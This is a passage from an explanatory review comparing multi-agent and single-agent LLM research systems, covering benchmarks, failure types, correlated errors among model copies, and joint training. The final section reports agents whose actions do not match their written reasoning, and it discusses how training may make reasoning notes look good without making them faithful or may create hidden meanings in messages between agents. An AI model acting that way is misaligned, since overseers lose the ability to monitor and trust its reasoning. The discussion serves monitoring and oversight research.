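Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies for this problem. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt, 53 showed no advantage when the single model could make several attempts. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below single models that sampled several answers or had a matched budget. The nine studies include Kim and colleagues' own, so the average is not entirely new evidence. In one of the other studies, for example, five agents that debated were right 71.5 per cent of the time,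 compared with 67.0 per cent for single answers, but a simple vote among the five agents' first answers, taken before the debate, reached 74.7 per cent.

Debate can make answers worse because agents also persuade each other of mistakes. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30 per cent chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10 per cent chance of switching to a wrong one. Agents that start at 80 per cent accuracy gain 6 points and lose 8, which leaves them at 78. If the chances of switching stay the same, accuracy moves towards 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent, whether it starts higher or lower. A strong agent may therefore have little to gain from discussion.

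Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched computation more strictly. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, to answer questions that require several linked facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent, debating agents 38.0 and a chain of workers 37.6. Teams led only with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning. Some models were exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60 per cent alone and 66 per cent as a chain or a debate on one of the two question sets, but Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini's budget setting does not control its thinking accurately, which can make teams look better than they are.

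Tran and Kiela explain the general result by the fact that messages between agents, like Billa's transcripts, cannot contain more information about the answer than the material they were made from. A lead agent that could read every page about stove bans and use it all perfectly would only lose information by relying on summaries. Real models use long texts less well, and the pages may not fit in one context window. Tran and Kiela accept that teams can catch up in those cases. Their single agent answered in one call, so the experiment does not test teams whose members search different sources.

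Teams of agents with different evidence don't always use it well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for each question between agents, so that they had to share it. When agents using an open-weight model debated the questions, they scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports a large advantage for teams on a navigation puzzle. Workflows of small GPT-5.4 models averaged 89.1 per cent, while the full-size GPT-5.4 scored 10.0 per cent. The larger model had only one attempt and the workflows made many calls, so computation was not matched. The result still shows that a well-chosen workflow of small models can far outperform a single call to a large one.

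### Failures between the agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems. They found 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Faults in system design, such as unclear tasks and roles, made up 44.2 per cent of failures. Agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another accounted for 32.3 per cent, and faulty checking of the result accounted for 23.5 per cent. Most of the systems ran on models from the GPT-4 era, so the proportions may have changed.

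At least the second group is hard to find by testing agents one at a time. In the stove example, one subagent might report calendar years and another hospital years that begin in April. Both reports would be correct, but the lead agent would compare periods that don't match. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) therefore argues that checks on each component cannot replace checks on the whole system.

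A separate checker is not enough by itself. Cemri and colleagues found that checking agents often looked only at superficial features of the work. In one of their experiments, adding a step that checked the result against the overall goal improved the results by 15.6 per cent. Because the checker was a separate part, the researchers could see how little it checked and add what was missing.

### Drexler's claim and the problem of copies

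Drexler sees the spread of such systems as support for his original view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent essay that looks back over two years of his writing on AI, he writes that "Compound, multi-component AI systems have become dominant." His footnote cites a weaker claim, made by Berkeley researchers in February 2024, that the best results increasingly came from compound systems. That claim also predates agents such as Kimi-Researcher. But even Kimi-Researcher relies on separate tools and a context manager, so Drexler is right that few products consist of a network alone.

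In 2019 he expected different systems to develop different competencies, but in many of today's teams the planner, searcher and checker are the same general model with different instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) shows that when every agent in a workflow used the same model, a single copy playing all the roles in turn in one conversation matched or slightly outperformed the team at a much lower cost.

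Copies also share faults, so using several of them as safeguards catches fewer errors than if their faults were independent. Suppose each of five agents is wrong on about 20 per cent of questions. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong on about 6 per cent. But if all five share a misconception that covers 15 per cent of questions, and only their remaining errors are independent, the majority will still be wrong on about 15 per cent, and five agreeing reports may be little better evidence than one.

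Anthropic's early research agents consistently chose web pages written to rank highly in search results over better but less prominent sources, such as academic papers. Starting more subagents would not have corrected this, because they all had the same bias. Engineers reduced it without retraining any model, by adding advice on source quality to the instructions, but only after human testers had noticed it.

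Drexler argues that a system can be trustworthy without every component being trustworthy, because competing planners, critics and monitors with different training would find it hard to collude and would expose each other's errors. This answers the objection only where the training really differs. A copy of the same model given the role of critic will look for mistakes, but it cannot recognise one that follows from something the model has wrongly learned. Anthropic's team of agents mixed Opus and Sonnet, but the same company trained both, so their blind spots may well overlap. A role-based design makes it easy to replace the checker with one from another company. With an end-to-end agent, such a checker could review the final report, but not a plan that the agent never hands over.

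### Training the roles together

Developers can also keep the roles and train them all on the final result. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) tested this. Training improved every workflow, but training one agent alone in the same structure worked at least as well as training a whole team of voters, or a coordinator with its workers. Joint training did better in one design, where an evaluator decided whether a generator should try again and each role had its own weights. The evaluator learned when to ask for another attempt, and the generator learned to complete its work in those later attempts.

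This is the intended benefit of joint training, but it makes component testing harder. Testing the generator only on its first attempts would underrate it, because it has learned to rely on getting another turn. Replacing the evaluator could also make the generator work worse, as with the estimator and controller in the braking assistant.

Other developers use a team of agents only during development. In *O-Researcher*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the agents divide up, debate and verify research tasks, then trained a single model on the resulting examples and refined it by reinforcement learning. People can inspect the agents' work before training, but the finished model has no separate verifier, much as DeepSeek's merged models have no separate mathematics specialist.

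Developers can also add separate components back after end-to-end training. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* describes ASearcher, a search agent that scored 51.1 on a research test called xBench with only basic search tools. Its developers then added a summary tool that ran on a different model, DeepSeek-V3, and combined the answers from 16 parallel runs. The score rose to 75.0, above those of Kimi-Researcher and OpenAI's Deep Research. ASearcher needed no further training for this, but 16 runs take far more computation than one, so the comparison is weak evidence about which way of training is better.

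### Text that no longer reflects the work

All of these systems produce text between their steps, which engineers can use as a readable interface only while it reflects the work being done. How far they can rely on it depends on what the next step can see. If a lead agent receives only the subagents' messages, its report has to depend on them, just as a translator in a chain depends on the transcript. An engineer who corrects 18 per cent to 8 per cent in a message can expect the correction to reach the report. A correction to the notes that a single model writes for itself may not reach the report, because the model can still see the pages it has read and may act on them directly.

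In 13.2 per cent of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded, an agent's action did not match the reasoning it had just written. The visible reasoning may also be incomplete. Tran and Kiela found that the length of the thoughts Gemini 2.5 displayed levelled off well below the thinking budget they had requested. Users cannot tell from the text alone whether the model had stopped thinking or stopped displaying its thoughts.

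Training can further weaken the link between a model's notes and what it did. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't penalise incomplete or inaccurate notes, as long as the answer is right. Rewarding the notes' appearance as well is riskier, because it favours notes that the grader scores highly, whether or not they describe what the model did. Developers who want to monitor a model through its reasoning text therefore have a reason not to let automated graders score that text during training, even though scoring could make it look better.

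The messages between roles in a research agent are more likely to keep their ordinary meaning if the roles are never trained together. A general model learned language from human text, and a planner that has never trained with a particular searcher has had no chance to develop private meanings with it. Under joint training, a phrase such as "check the hospital data" could come to trigger a more specific action than the words describe. Engineers can test for this by giving the same messages to a person, or to a model that never trained with the team, and comparing the results. If the substitute does much worse than the original searcher, although it is just as good at other searches, the messages probably have extra meaning for the original searcher.
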